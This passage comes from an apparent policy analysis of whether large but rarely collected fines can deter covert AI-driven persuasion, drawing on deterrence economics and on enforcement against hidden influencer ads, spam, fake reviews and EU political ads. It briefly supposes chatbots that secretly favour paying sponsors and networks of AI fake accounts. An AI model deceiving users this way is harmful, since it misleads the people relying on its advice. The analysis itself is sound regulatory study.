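Even in the last row, an error rate of one in 10,000 hardly affects deterrence, since the fine has to rise by only 11%. But ten of the eleven businesses fined a billion euros have done nothing wrong. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the risk of mistakes can justify a much lower fine when people dislike risk, because people who obey a law usually far outnumber those who break it.

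The best way to avoid imposing large fines on innocent people is to spend more on determining guilt accurately, which also increases deterrence. Requiring stronger proof would protect the innocent too, but it would let more of the guilty go. AI detectors alone would be a poor basis for such large fines, since most of their flags can be false when covert messages are rare.

### Courts that hesitate

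The people who impose penalties may refuse to impose one they find excessive. Becker raised this possibility, and *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) models it. In the model, courts must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt, and the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises because a wrongful conviction would do more harm. Andreoni concludes that imposing the maximum penalty for every offense may encourage crime.

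Whether a larger fine deters more depends on how much the conviction rate falls in response. Suppose courts convict half of the accused when the fine is €10 million, and a new law raises the fine to €100 million. If courts then convict 10%, the expected penalty for someone on trial doubles, from €5 million to €10 million. If they convict only 4%, the expected penalty falls to €4 million, and the harsher law deters less.

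There is good historical evidence that juries convict less often when the punishment is harsher. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, studied trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1772 and 1871. England was abolishing the death penalty for one offence after another, so they could compare how convictions changed for those offences and for offences whose penalty stayed the same. Abolition raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). The American Revolution provided a second test. It stopped Britain from shipping convicts to America, and the chance of conviction then rose by about five points. Both effects lasted. A fine is much milder than hanging, so the effect on a modern company's trial would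 presumably be smaller.

*The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment on fines with 192 participants. Some could steal money intended for charity, which might also disappear by chance if they left it alone. Others acted as judges and decided whether to fine the suspect, knowing only that the money was gone. Judges punished less often when the fine was high and the evidence was weak, and they cared far more about fining an innocent person than about letting a thief go. Potential thieves responded more to the quality of the evidence than to the size of the fine.

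Covert persuasion cases tend to have weak evidence, so courts may well hesitate over them too. Steve Kramer's acquittal is only a loose example, because the jury may have accepted his legal defence. Regulators such as the FCC avoid part of this problem because they can impose a fine without a jury, but they may still hesitate over a ruinous fine, and the company will spend more on fighting it.

### Paying to hide

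A heavier fine also gives operators a stronger reason to hide. Polinsky and Shavell credit the point to the economist Arun Malik, who published a model of it in 1990. In their own 1990 paper, they allow the probability of detection to fall as the fine rises, and find that this could make the best fine either higher or lower.

In a hypothetical case, a careless operator faces a 1% chance of a sanction. He can cut that chance to 0.01% by spending €20,000 on precautions against detection, such as running the AI model on his own computers and paying through intermediaries.

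| Fine | Expected cost if careless | Cost of precautions plus expected fine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €10,000 | €20,100 | Careless |
| €10 million | €100,000 | €21,000 | Hide |
| €100 million | €1 million | €30,000 | Hide |
| €1 billion | €10 million | €120,000 | Hide |

A fine slightly above €100 million would deter a campaign worth €1 million if the operator took no precautions, but with precautions it takes more than €9.8 billion. Raising the fine never makes the campaign more attractive in this example, because the operator could already hide when the fine was lower. But once the fine passes about €2 million, he hides, and each further increase adds very little to his costs. The authorities then catch one-hundredth as many operators as they did when the fine was below that level.

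The cost of precautions deters some people. With a €10 million fine, a marketer who expects to earn €15,000 gives up, because concealing the campaign and risking the fine without concealment would each cost him more than that. For larger campaigns, a realistic fine can at most add the price of good concealment to the operator's expenses. Making concealment more expensive or less effective would therefore do more than raising the fine again.

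### No reason to stop at a small offence

If every offence brings the maximum penalty, someone who has decided to break the law has no reason to limit the damage. Stigler's example is a thief who would lose his hand for stealing $5 and so might as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. An operator who risks the largest possible fine for posting 100 fake comments faces no larger fine for posting 100,000.

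The harm formula normally provides marginal deterrence because the fine rises with the harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, each gallon of waste in a lake does $100 of harm, so a polluter's expected fine should rise from $100 for one gallon to $500 for five. But when the chance of a sanction is very low, the fine for almost every offence reaches the maximum. With a 0.1% chance and a maximum of €35 million, any campaign that does more than €35,000 of harm gets the same fine as one that does €35 million.

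A fine for each message would help, as long as the operator can pay the total. The authorities can also concentrate on the worst campaigns, so that the chance of being caught rises with the harm. Part of this rise needs no extra enforcement, because every additional message is another chance of exposure. Stigler notes, however, that the added risk from each offense gives criminals a strong incentive to strike rarely and for large sums. A covert persuader could release one damaging fake recording just before a vote instead of arguing online for months.

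### Paying for the ones who got away

If the chance of a sanction is 0.1%, an operator fined €1 billion for a campaign worth €1 million is in effect also paying for 999 others who escaped sanction. Many people would call that unjust, even if they despise what he did.

Polinsky and Shavell include this reaction in their model by assuming that people value penalties that match the gravity of the act. The fair penalty does not depend on the chance of being caught, while the penalty needed for deterrence rises as that chance falls. The two can be close when detection is common, but the penalty needed for deterrence is much larger than the fair one when detection is rare. If people will not tolerate a fine above $100 for double parking, and deterrence requires an expected fine of $10, the authorities have to catch 10% of offenders. With a $10,000 fine, catching 0.1% would be enough.

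Fairness may limit fines on companies less than fines on individuals, since few people feel sorry for a corporation. But innocent shareholders and customers may bear much of the cost. Whether a fine seems fair also depends on the offence. A billion-euro fine would look absurd for an undisclosed restaurant commission but might not for a secret attempt to swing a national election. People may also resent a system that punishes one offender and misses hundreds, and a larger fine doesn't solve that problem.

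### How attitudes to risk change the sum

A small chance of ruin deters people who dislike risk more than a certain loss of the same average size, which makes high fines more effective. In Kaplow's numerical example, converted into euros, someone with €1.2 million could gain €100,000 from an offence, and the fine would take the full €1.3 million. Deterring a risk-neutral person would take a 7.7% chance of that fine, but 3.9% is enough with the moderate dislike of risk that Kaplow assumes.

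Disliking risk can halve the probability of being caught that is needed to deter someone, but it can't plausibly reduce it to 0.1%. By Kaplow's formula, a 0.1% chance would deter this person only if he disliked risk about five times as much. He would then give up 89% of everything he owned to avoid a coin toss for all of it. Few people who run fake accounts for a living can be that cautious.

Kaplow also finds that when people dislike risk, the best fine can be lower than the maximum, because some will offend anyway and the fear of ruin harms them without benefiting anyone. A government more concerned about voters than about the distress of covert persuaders may give this argument little weight.

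Risk-seeking people are a greater problem. In Becker's model, they respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the punishment, so a government that cut that chance and raised the fine in proportion would get more crime. If losing 100 times as much money feels only ten times as bad to an operator, the fine needed to deter him rises with the inverse square of the chance of being caught. Cutting that chance to a tenth would require a fine 100 times as large.

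| Sanction probability | Fine needed for a risk-neutral operator | Fine needed for this risk-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €10 million | €100 million |
| 1% | €100 million | €10 billion |
| 0.1% | €1 billion | €1 trillion |

Doubling a prison sentence may also make it less than twice as threatening. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the shame of prison may come mostly with the first short stay, and people care less about distant years than about the next one. An operator with few assets behaves like a risk-seeker when he faces a large fine, whatever his temperament, because he can't lose more than he has.

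All of these sums depend on how likely the operator thinks he is to be caught. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that people may be unable to tell small probabilities apart and may treat anything below 1% as 1%. In that case, a €100 million fine would deter the €1 million campaign even if the true chance of detection were 0.1%. This is probably the best hope for high fines. But an operator can also round 0.1% down to zero, as experienced operators probably do, and then no fine will deter him.

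### When severity can replace certainty

A larger fine can make up for some missing detection when the operator has much more to lose than to gain and the authorities can collect the fine. For example, a company with €500 million in assets might stand to earn €1 million from undisclosed sponsorship in a country where 5% of such breaches end in a fine. To deter it, the fine has to exceed €20 million, which the company can pay and a court might well accept. If the penalty is only €10 million, doubling it deters as much as doubling the detection rate and costs the state very little. The red-light experiments in Israel and San Francisco are consistent with this, since higher fines deterred drivers who had a real chance of getting a ticket.

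If the detection rate in the same example is 0.1%, the necessary fine is €1 billion, twice what the company owns. That is also well above the fine at which hiding becomes worthwhile in the example of precautions. Raising the fine from €20 million to the full €500 million would increase the expected penalty only from €20,000 to €500,000, which is half of what the company stands to gain. No fine can deter a contractor in Moscow who will never have to pay it.

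## Did bans on other hidden persuasion work when few were caught?

Bans on other hidden persuasion mostly did not work, at least among people who wanted to stay hidden. Governments have tried to stop unlabelled influencer adverts, deceptive junk email, companies' fake customer reviews and undisclosed bots. The maximum penalties were often high, but few offenders faced them, and covert AI persuaders are in much the same position. Behaviour changed noticeably where regulators pursued people they could name, as in Germany, and where email companies blocked messages without waiting for a court.

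### American influencers and their sponsors

In December 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that anyone a brand pays for a social media post must clearly disclose the payment. Both the brand and the influencer can be liable for hiding it. The FTC wrote to 90 prominent influencers and marketers in 2017 to remind them of the rule, and in 2019 it told influencers to put the label, such as #ad, at the beginning of the post.

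Influencers and brands that hid adverts faced a tiny risk of a penalty. Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, explain that the FTC learns of hidden adverts mainly from consumer complaints, so it is far more likely to hear about a celebrity than about someone with a small following. When they wrote, it had not fined any influencers. Warner Bros. and the fashion brand Lord & Taylor settled their cases without paying anything. Only Teami, a diet tea company, paid a fine. A celebrity can charge about $250,000 for one post, so the $1 million fine equalled the price of about four posts.

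To find out how many influencers complied, Ershov and his co-authors collected more than 100 million posts that mentioned 268 brands on Twitter (now X) between 2014 and 2021. About 773,000 were labelled as adverts. They trained a program to tell the language of labelled adverts, such as "use code", from ordinary talk about brands, and ran it on the unlabelled posts. After correcting for the program's known errors, they estimated that about 19 million of these were hidden adverts, so 96% of sponsored posts had no label.

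The estimate assumes that hidden adverts sound like labelled ones, which nobody can check directly. But a version of the program designed to undercount hidden adverts still gave 82%. Readers also miss them. When the researchers removed the labels from real adverts, 34% of Twitter users shown them could not tell that they were sponsored.

Tighter rules made little difference. The average brand hid 98.4% of its adverts in 2014 and 94.4% in 2021. Financial incentives probably explain much of this. Spread over the hidden adverts in the study, Teami's fine comes to about five cents each, and even that overstates the risk, because the study's 268 brands were only part of the market. *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2021) reports that an influencer with a modest following earns around $10 a post.

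A few brands did obey. After the 2019 guidance, nine of the 268, including Best Buy, Foot Locker and Disney, moved their labels to the start of the post and began to label a much larger share of their adverts. These tended to be older companies in traditional industries, while brands founded after 2000 hid more.

Compliance was also poor in Europe, where consumer law already required influencers to disclose advertising. The Law Society of Ireland's *Influencers face probes after EU-wide sweep* (2024) reports that the European Commission and authorities from 24 countries checked 576 influencers. Of these, 97% posted commercial content, but only one in five consistently labelled it. The authorities planned to investigate more than 300 of them, so the sweep at least gave many influencers a reason to worry.

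### What happened when Germany fined influencers

In October 2016 Germany's state media authorities published guidance explaining that existing advertising rules applied to influencers. A wave of court cases followed. In June 2017 a fitness YouTuber had to pay more than €10,000 for an unlabelled video. A court in Hagen fined a fashion influencer and made her add #ad to posts that fashion brands had paid for. These events raised influencers' perceived risk while the legal penalties stayed the same, so Germany is an unusually good test of whether perceived risk matters.

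Spain had no similar rules, so Ershov and Mitchell used it as a comparison. In their working paper, they matched about 600 influencers in each country and followed their Instagram posts from before the guidance until 2019. The published version, Ershov and Mitchell (2025), reports that many more German influencers labelled their adverts, that sponsored content rose by 12%, and that followers saw a larger share of hidden adverts than before.

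The two economists have a plausible explanation for this odd-looking result. Suppose that 20 of an influencer's 100 posts are adverts and none has a label. Her followers will suspect every post a little. If she then labels ten of the adverts, only ten of the other 90 posts are adverts, so her followers have reason to trust unlabelled posts more. That makes hidden adverts more valuable and tempts her to post more of them. Consistent with this, hidden adverts gained likes relative to ordinary posts after the guidance.

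The same thing could happen with AI. If honest companies label their bots, as the EU's AI Act now requires, people may start to assume that unlabeled accounts belong to humans. An operator who ignored the rule would then benefit from everyone else's compliance.

German influencers still seem to be much more open about sponsorship than American ones. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) found that most sponsored posts by German influencers had a label, and attributed this to strict regulation. Among the 100 American influencers in its sample, 88% of sponsored posts had no label. Other researchers have estimated that German influencers hide between 40% and 60% of their adverts, which is still far below the American figures. The samples are small and the methods differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

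Even a warning can help. *Regulatory Warnings and Endorsement Disclosures on Social Media* examined nearly 150,000 Instagram posts over six years and found that influencers who received an FTC notice labelled more of their adverts afterwards. Other influencers within the FTC's reach also labelled more, although they had received no notice. The second finding is better evidence of deterrence, because these people were reacting to what had happened to someone else. These increases can be consistent with the 96% figure, because labelling can rise from a very low level and still leave most adverts hidden.

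Influencers, unlike the people behind covert AI persuasion, are public figures, so the FTC knew where to send its notices and German courts knew whom to fine. An influencer also depends on followers who know her face, so she can't abandon her account and start again the next day, as the owner of a thousand fake accounts can.

### Junk email after the CAN-SPAM Act

The American CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004, allows unsolicited commercial email but requires the sender to use an honest subject line, give a postal address and let people opt out. According to the FTC's guide to the law, the maximum penalty is $53,088 per email, so a spammer who sent a million illegal emails could in theory owe $53 billion. The maximum was lower in 2004, before inflation adjustments, but even a hundredth of that total would ruin almost any spammer. The act is therefore quite a good test of whether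 an enormous fine can deter people when the chance of having to pay it is tiny.

Very few spammers had to pay. Only the FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can bring cases. Fenwick's *Remember the CAN-SPAM Act?*, a law firm's note, describes a period of slow enforcement before the credit company Experian agreed to pay $650,000. The largest penalty so far is the $2.95 million that the FTC obtained from the security company Verkada in 2024, according to Adaptive Security's *CAN-SPAM Act Requirements* (2026). That equals today's maximum penalty for about 56 emails. Experian and Verkada are also established companies and easier to find than professional spammers, who avoid having a known address.

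In *CAN SPAM Act*, Kigerl (2009) studied 2.07 million junk emails sent to decoy addresses between 1998 and 2008. He found no change in the volume of spam when the CAN-SPAM Act took effect. The share of emails with an opt-out or a postal address did not rise either. Compliance with the rule on honest subject lines fell by about nine percentage points, but this probably had little to do with the law, because the decline began around 2002, before the law took effect, and his software was bad at judging subject lines.

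His estimate of the law's effect on volume is imprecise. Spam in his archive was growing by about 7% a month and varied a lot, so the estimate is consistent with anything from a 55% fall to a 69% rise, and he could have missed a substantial effect. The evidence on compliance is more convincing, because an earlier study that he cites supports it. That study checked about 1,100 emails six months after the law took effect and found that 14.3% met the law's basic requirements. Two years later, only 5.7% did.

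Spammers had good reason not to comply. In one operation, about one message in 12.5 million led to a sale, so profit depended on sending huge numbers of emails to people who did not want them. Letting people opt out would have shrunk the mailing list, and an honest subject line would have helped readers and filters delete the message.

Later research offers some evidence that enforcement reduced spam. Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, compared 5.5 million junk emails with news reports of enforcement, month by month until 2013. Less spam arrived in the month after an increase in trials and convictions of spammers. Fines had no visible effect, and he attributes this to many spammers being able to afford them. Spam was also lower when spammers spent more days in detention, but higher when the news reported more detentions. He suspects that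 short detentions made the punishment seem trivial.

These are correlations, and the last one may exist because police arrest more spammers when there is more spam. Still, the pattern fits Nagin's view that people fear arrest and the first stretch of prison more than an additional penalty. It also suggests that the law was weak largely because, as Kigerl says, it mostly went unenforced.

### What did reduce spam

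Email companies and internet providers did far more than the courts to reduce spam. In its 2005 report to Congress, the FTC argued that the CAN-SPAM Act was working and that spam had begun to fall, but it admitted that better filtering might explain more of the decline than the law did (Mark 2005, *FTC: CAN-SPAM Is Working*).

Spam fell most sharply in November 2008, when McColo, a hosting company in California, was cut off by its two internet providers. McColo had customers who controlled botnets, which are networks of infected computers that send spam without their owners' knowledge. Complaints about the company had achieved nothing, but the providers acted after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) confirms a sharp drop in spam at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, and cites reports that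 volumes elsewhere fell by as much as two thirds.

Nobody had to identify or convict a spammer for this to happen, but the spammers were also free to start again. According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), spam began to rise two weeks after the shutdown of this one company and was back to its old level in four months.

Cutting off payments may have worked better. *Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, starts from the point that spam for fake Viagra or pirated software makes money only if customers can buy something. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, told Krebs on Security that his research group had made test purchases from sellers of pirated software. One software company then pursued the banks behind all the test purchases of its products. This nearly shut down the whole trade in pirated brand-name software overnight, though a couple of sellers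 survived by dropping that company's products. The method needs a sale to trace, so it might work against a chatbot that secretly promotes a shop, but not against a political operator, who takes no money from the people he persuades.

Google now sets the strictest rules on bulk email. In 2022 Gmail began to require some technical proof that senders are who they claim to be. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of messages without such proof that reached users then fell by 75%. This is Google's own figure, and it does not separate senders who complied from those whose mail Gmail rejected. Gmail also blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day.

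Since February 2024, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses has had to prove their identity, let people unsubscribe with one click and keep complaints below a set level. Congress had required a way to opt out 20 years earlier, but a sender who ignored that law would probably never be penalized. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, messages that break Gmail's rules have faced temporary or permanent rejection since November 2025, so a sender who ignores them may lose their audience. Rejection is a milder penalty than $53,088 an email, but it is quick and doesn't depend on finding the sender.

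### Fake reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, describes how Amazon sellers buy fake reviews through large private groups on Facebook and other sites. Some of these sellers' products already had many reviews and high ratings. The purchases briefly raised a product's rating and its number of reviews. The researchers also used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that manipulated ratings have a large effect on sales.

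The researchers could study this market because sellers had to recruit strangers to write reviews. The same team's *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* explains that the recruiting took place in groups that outsiders managed to observe. A seller who uses AI to write the reviews has less need to recruit anyone, though he still needs accounts to post them from. AI therefore probably makes fake reviews harder to detect than they were when the researchers collected their data.

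In October 2024 the FTC's rule on consumer reviews took effect. It bans six practices:

- fake reviews, including reviews by people who never used the product
- payment for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- reviews by company insiders who do not disclose the connection
- supposedly independent review sites that the company controls
- suppression of bad reviews
- the sale or purchase of fake followers, likes and views

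The FTC can take violators of its Consumer Reviews Rule straight to federal court and seek more than $53,000 per violation, but for over a year it took no public action. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* dates its first public step to 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies. It did not name them, which spared them any damage to their reputation. The FTC had learned of the conduct from consumer complaints and from information the companies themselves had submitted, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026).

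*Seeing Stars* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the first cases, which came in spring 2026. In April the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly makes children taller. It accused them of rewarding customers for five-star reviews, having employees post fake ones, and creating fake social media profiles to praise the product on the company's own pages. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service for allegedly advertising nonexistent local repair businesses and giving them five-star reviews. In October Newsroom America (2026) reported that a federal court had halted Digital Forensics Corporation, a firm that sells help to victims of sextortion, after the FTC accused it of fraud and deceptive reviews.

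The TruHeight case is the closest match to covert persuasion with fake accounts, but the fake profiles were only part of the complaint, much of which was about false claims that the supplement worked. A company that used fake profiles to promote a decent product would give the FTC fewer reasons to investigate.

It is too early to know whether the rule has reduced fake reviews. Measuring that would require counting them the same way before and after October 2024, and platforms constantly delete suspicious reviews, which would change the count regardless of the rule. A Cambridge study from December 2025 put the price of 200 fake comments at about ten euros, which suggests that the wider trade in fake popularity was still doing well.

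### California's bot law

Of these rules, California's law against undisclosed bots forbids the conduct closest to covert AI persuasion, but its effect on behaviour is unknown and would be hard to measure. Researchers can count adverts that lack an #ad label because a hidden advert usually still mentions a brand. To count undisclosed bots, they would first have to know which accounts were bots.

The law applies only to sales and votes, so it probably would not have covered the University of Zurich's Reddit accounts, which argued about all kinds of topics and supported no candidate. Fines of up to $2,500 per violation would add up quickly for a large network. But a company that openly runs a customer service bot loses little by labelling it, while a network of fake voters would defeat its own purpose, so compliance is probably highest where disclosure matters least.

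### How closely these cases resemble covert AI persuasion

| Rule | Can authorities name the offender? | What happened to behaviour | What probably caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer adverts, United States | Usually | Hidden share fell from 98% to 94% in seven years | FTC notices, and reputation at a few older brands |
| Influencer adverts, Germany | Usually | Many more labels, but also more hidden adverts | Court cases and fines |
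| Junk email, United States | Rarely | No visible improvement after the law | Filters and internet providers later reduced the spam people saw |
| Fake reviews, United States | Often, because the seller benefits | Unknown | Unknown |
| Undisclosed bots, California | Rarely | Unknown | Unknown |

Like an influencer, a company whose chatbot secretly favours a sponsor has a name and a reputation, and gives advice that looks sincere. The German experience suggests that a few well-publicised fines could persuade many such companies to disclose their sponsors. But influencers post in public, where a rival, a researcher or a regulator's software can read everything they write. Only the user and the company see a chatbot's recommendation, so regulators would find it harder to bring the first few cases.

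Networks of fake accounts are more like spammers. They are automated, cost little and can operate from anywhere, so a law that depended on finding their owners would probably do as badly as CAN-SPAM did. The remedy that worked for email would only partly work against them. Gmail can recognise most spam because spam is repetitive and usually tries to sell something or steal a password. AI comments on a forum may have neither feature, and detectors do badly on short posts. Gmail also requires senders to prove their identity, which is more promising because it doesn't depend on judging what a message contains. A social network could ask the same of people who open accounts, but many users have good reasons to stay anonymous, which was not much of a concern when email companies identified bulk advertisers.

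All of these rules concern commerce, except the part of California's law that covers votes. Influencers, spammers and review buyers want money, so a fine or a lost sale directly weakens their reason for breaking the rule. Political operators and foreign states have other aims, and the Russian campaigns continued after sanctions, which suggests that these groups would respond even less to penalties.

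## Do rarely enforced penalties mainly push out scrupulous actors?

To a large extent they do. When punishment is very unlikely, the people who still obey a rule are mostly those with a conscience or with a lot to lose. Such a rule can still do some good, depending on how much harm these people were doing before they stopped and whether somebody worse takes over their audience.

### Who obeys a rule without enforcement

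An operator who expects to gain *g* from a covert campaign goes ahead if

*g* > *p*(*f* + *r*) + *c*

where *p* is the chance of a sanction as he sees it, *f* is the fine that the authorities could collect from him, and *r* is the business and reputation he would lose along with it. The last term, *c*, is what breaking the rule costs him even if nobody ever finds out, such as guilt or the strain of keeping a secret.

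Suppose a software company could earn €100,000 from hidden sponsorship, but has a 1.9% chance of a sanction that would bring a €5 million fine and €5 million in lost business. Its expected loss is €190,000, so it would stay honest even if its managers had no scruples. A marketer who hopes to earn €5,000 from fake accounts, and has a 0.15% chance of losing the €50,000 he owns, has an expected loss of €75, so only a strong dislike of deceiving people would stop him.

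A ban therefore deters people with a conscience (a high *c*), a reputation (a high *r*), assets (a high *f*) or a known address, which makes them easier to trace and so raises *p*. Those who carry on lack most of these. The selection argument is that if they also tend to do more harm than those who stop, the average operator will be more harmful after the ban than before it. The old slogan against gun control, "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns", follows the same logic. It is true by definition, but a gun ban could still raise or lower the number of shootings.

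### Fewer operators, more or less harm

Suppose 100 operators each reach 1,000 people. Eighty are scrupulous and do one unit of harm each, because they avoid outright lies. The other 20 do ten units each, for a total of 280 units. A new ban with almost no enforcement then persuades 70 of the scrupulous operators to stop.

| Situation | Operators | Unscrupulous share | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
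| Before the ban | 100 | 20% | 280 |
| Nobody takes over the abandoned audience | 30 | 67% | 210 |
| Unscrupulous operators take over 10% of it | 30 | 67% | 280 |
| Unscrupulous operators take over 50% of it | 30 | 67% | 560 |

The unscrupulous share is 67% in every row after the ban, so it doesn't show whether the ban helped. Total harm rises once unscrupulous operators take over more than a tenth of the abandoned audience, because they do ten times as much harm per person. If they did only twice as much, total harm would rise only once they took over more than half of that audience.

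How much the remaining operators take over depends on whether they compete with those who quit. A shop that stops buying fake reviews ranks below rivals that still buy them and loses some customers to them. When an advertiser leaves an auction, the remaining bidders pay less for the space. But when a university abandons an experiment on a forum, a contractor in Moscow gains no new opportunity to manipulate people there. The example also assumes that scrupulous operators fall silent, when many would keep persuading people openly.

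### Political adverts on Google and Meta

The European Union provided a rough test in October 2025, when its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising took full effect. Platforms that sell political adverts must label and archive them and publish details of spending and targeting. According to *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Hungarian institute Political Capital, Google stopped selling such adverts in the EU on 22 September and Meta on 6 October. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025).

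It is an imperfect test, because no law banned the adverts and the people who lost them were close to the opposite of covert persuaders. Meta had required political advertisers to prove who they were since 2018, and its public archive let anyone look up what they had bought. But the system relied on buyers being honest. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites an estimate that Meta failed to detect 92.3% of the political adverts in the EU whose buyers had not declared them. So even before the ban, the archive mostly held the adverts of buyers who had declared them.

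When Meta and Google stopped running political ads, outsiders also lost much of their ability to spot the people who carried on. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), a commentary from a Dutch research programme, reports that Google deleted seven years of European records. The regulation's replacement, a central EU archive, was due in April 2026 at the earliest, and until then researchers had to rely on what campaigns reported about themselves. Of 65 campaigns in the Dutch election of October 2025, only 43 stated which media they had used.

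### Who kept advertising in Hungary

Hungary held a parliamentary election in April 2026, and its government had been one of Europe's heaviest online advertisers. During the official campaign, the country still had no working authority to enforce the new rules against sponsors, according to *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a briefing by the Berlin-based civil liberties group Liberties. A Hungarian sponsor therefore faced almost no chance of a legal sanction at home.

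Hunyadi and colleagues found that most political adverts still disappeared. Most of the big spenders had stopped or switched to much less political material. The remaining adverts came mainly from the government's side, and some seemed designed to test the filters. One showed a fox warning animals on the banks of the river Tisza about a property tax. The main opposition party is also called Tisza.

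The group behind that cartoon, the National Resistance Movement, has close ties to Fidesz, then the ruling party. Krekó and Molnár, in a later article also called *The Houdini Ads*, counted 94 adverts for nine AI-generated videos between October and mid-February. Meta eventually labelled 89 of them political, but by then the group had spent at least €148,000. Its four most popular videos had 28, 17, 10 and 10 million views, while comparable videos without paid promotion had 14,000 to 57,000.

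A page called Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures") used AI-generated videos to promote small opposition parties against Tisza's candidate, although those parties denied any connection with it. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) reports that the page ran 121 adverts for five videos in 50 days. Meta identified all of them as political and removed many, usually within a day. In 96% of cases, the page advertised the same video again on the day the old advert ended or the day after. Meta never acted on the pattern, so the page's only penalty was losing one advert at a time.

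This fits the selection argument quite well, and Liberties concludes that the ban disadvantaged those who complied. But the best-known comparison between the two sides is weak evidence for it. Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site, reported that 14 of Fidesz's 106 constituency candidates placed 181 adverts in January 2026, of which 162 got past Meta. The Tisza opponents of the four busiest advertisers placed none, but they had apparently never bought any, so the ban cannot have stopped them. The other 92 Fidesz candidates did not get such adverts through either.

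The ban also cut spending most on the government's side. In the nine months before it took effect, Hungarian political advertisers spent €10.6 million on Google and Meta. Pro-government actors paid for 87% of that, or about €1 million a month. Afterwards, the National Resistance Movement is known to have spent roughly €35,000 a month. The true total was higher, since Meta publishes spending only for adverts it has recognised as political, and Fidesz's online networks ran more than 4,000 recruitment adverts. Even so, the least scrupulous advertisers lost a great deal of their advertising.

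They tried to make up for the lost reach in ways that are harder to trace. In August 2025 somebody offered the owners of about 50 Hungarian meme accounts up to €10,000 each for their pages, according to Liberties' first briefing of the same title (2025). Several owners suspected that the buyer wanted the pages for pro-government messages once the adverts had gone. Fidesz also organised nearly 50,000 supporters in a "Fight Club" to like and share its posts. Hunyadi and colleagues judged in December that these efforts only partly replaced the lost reach. No one has measured how much reach fake accounts and paid influencers added, so Hungary could belong in any of the table's three post-ban rows.

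### Candidates who broke the rule openly

People with public reputations broke the rule in other countries too. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes research on the Cypriot election of May 2026. At least 2,457 adverts got past Meta's checks, many of them from candidates' official accounts, and one candidate was still advertising after 19 violations. Meta removed less than 1% of the adverts while they were running. On TikTok, which has banned political adverts since 2019, the researchers found 887 from all 15 registered parties.

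Dutch politicians behaved similarly. Parties and local candidates had placed more than 500 of the roughly 7,000 adverts that University of Amsterdam researchers checked in early 2026, according to Dutch News' *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"*.

These politicians all had something to lose, but breaking Meta's rule put none of it at risk. The worst outcome was a deleted advert, and a voter who saw the advert would hardly think less of the candidate for buying it. People protect their reputations by obeying a rule only if others would disapprove of breaking it, so the selection argument overstates how many people will obey a rule they can break without shame.

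But the anonymous advertisers in Cyprus were worse than the named ones. Five campaigns spread false claims about candidates and opinion polls in the last days before the vote. Google, which checks advertisers' identities, had only one violator, with 15 adverts.

### Germany's posters

German parties had used the old system openly, and mainstream parties had used it most. In the three months before the 2025 federal election, political advertisers spent about €14 million. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of that spending and the Greens for about ten times as much, according to *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising. The group argues that the change "probably helped shape the result" of the September 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, because it took a tool from centrist parties but didn't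 change the algorithms that reward angry posts.

That is plausible, but spending shares are not evidence that any votes moved. The centre parties also found other ways to campaign. In *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, Dachwitz (2026) reports that campaigners in three eastern German states put the money into events, better content, cinema adverts and regional newspapers. Saxony-Anhalt alone had 40,000 more election posters than last time, only partly because of new parties. Dachwitz did not ask the AfD, and campaigners may exaggerate how well they adapted, but the number of posters is easy to check. Votta notes in *Political Ad Spend Tracker* that political advertising in the Netherlands has also shifted back towards traditional media, which now have to disclose more.

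In Germany, then, many of the people the ban pushed out of one channel moved to others that are just as open. Groups with no such alternative lost out. Dachwitz reports that Meta's ban also covers civil society organisations, and CJR's *Meta's Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) describes news outlets whose adverts disappeared because Meta classed the adverts as political or social.

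### What happened to covert research

The University of Zurich's researchers are the clearest example of scrupulous actors who faced consequences for a covert campaign. The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team drew intense public criticism. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to justify the method better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to 404 Media, the committee now plans stricter reviews and wants to consult online communities before such experiments.

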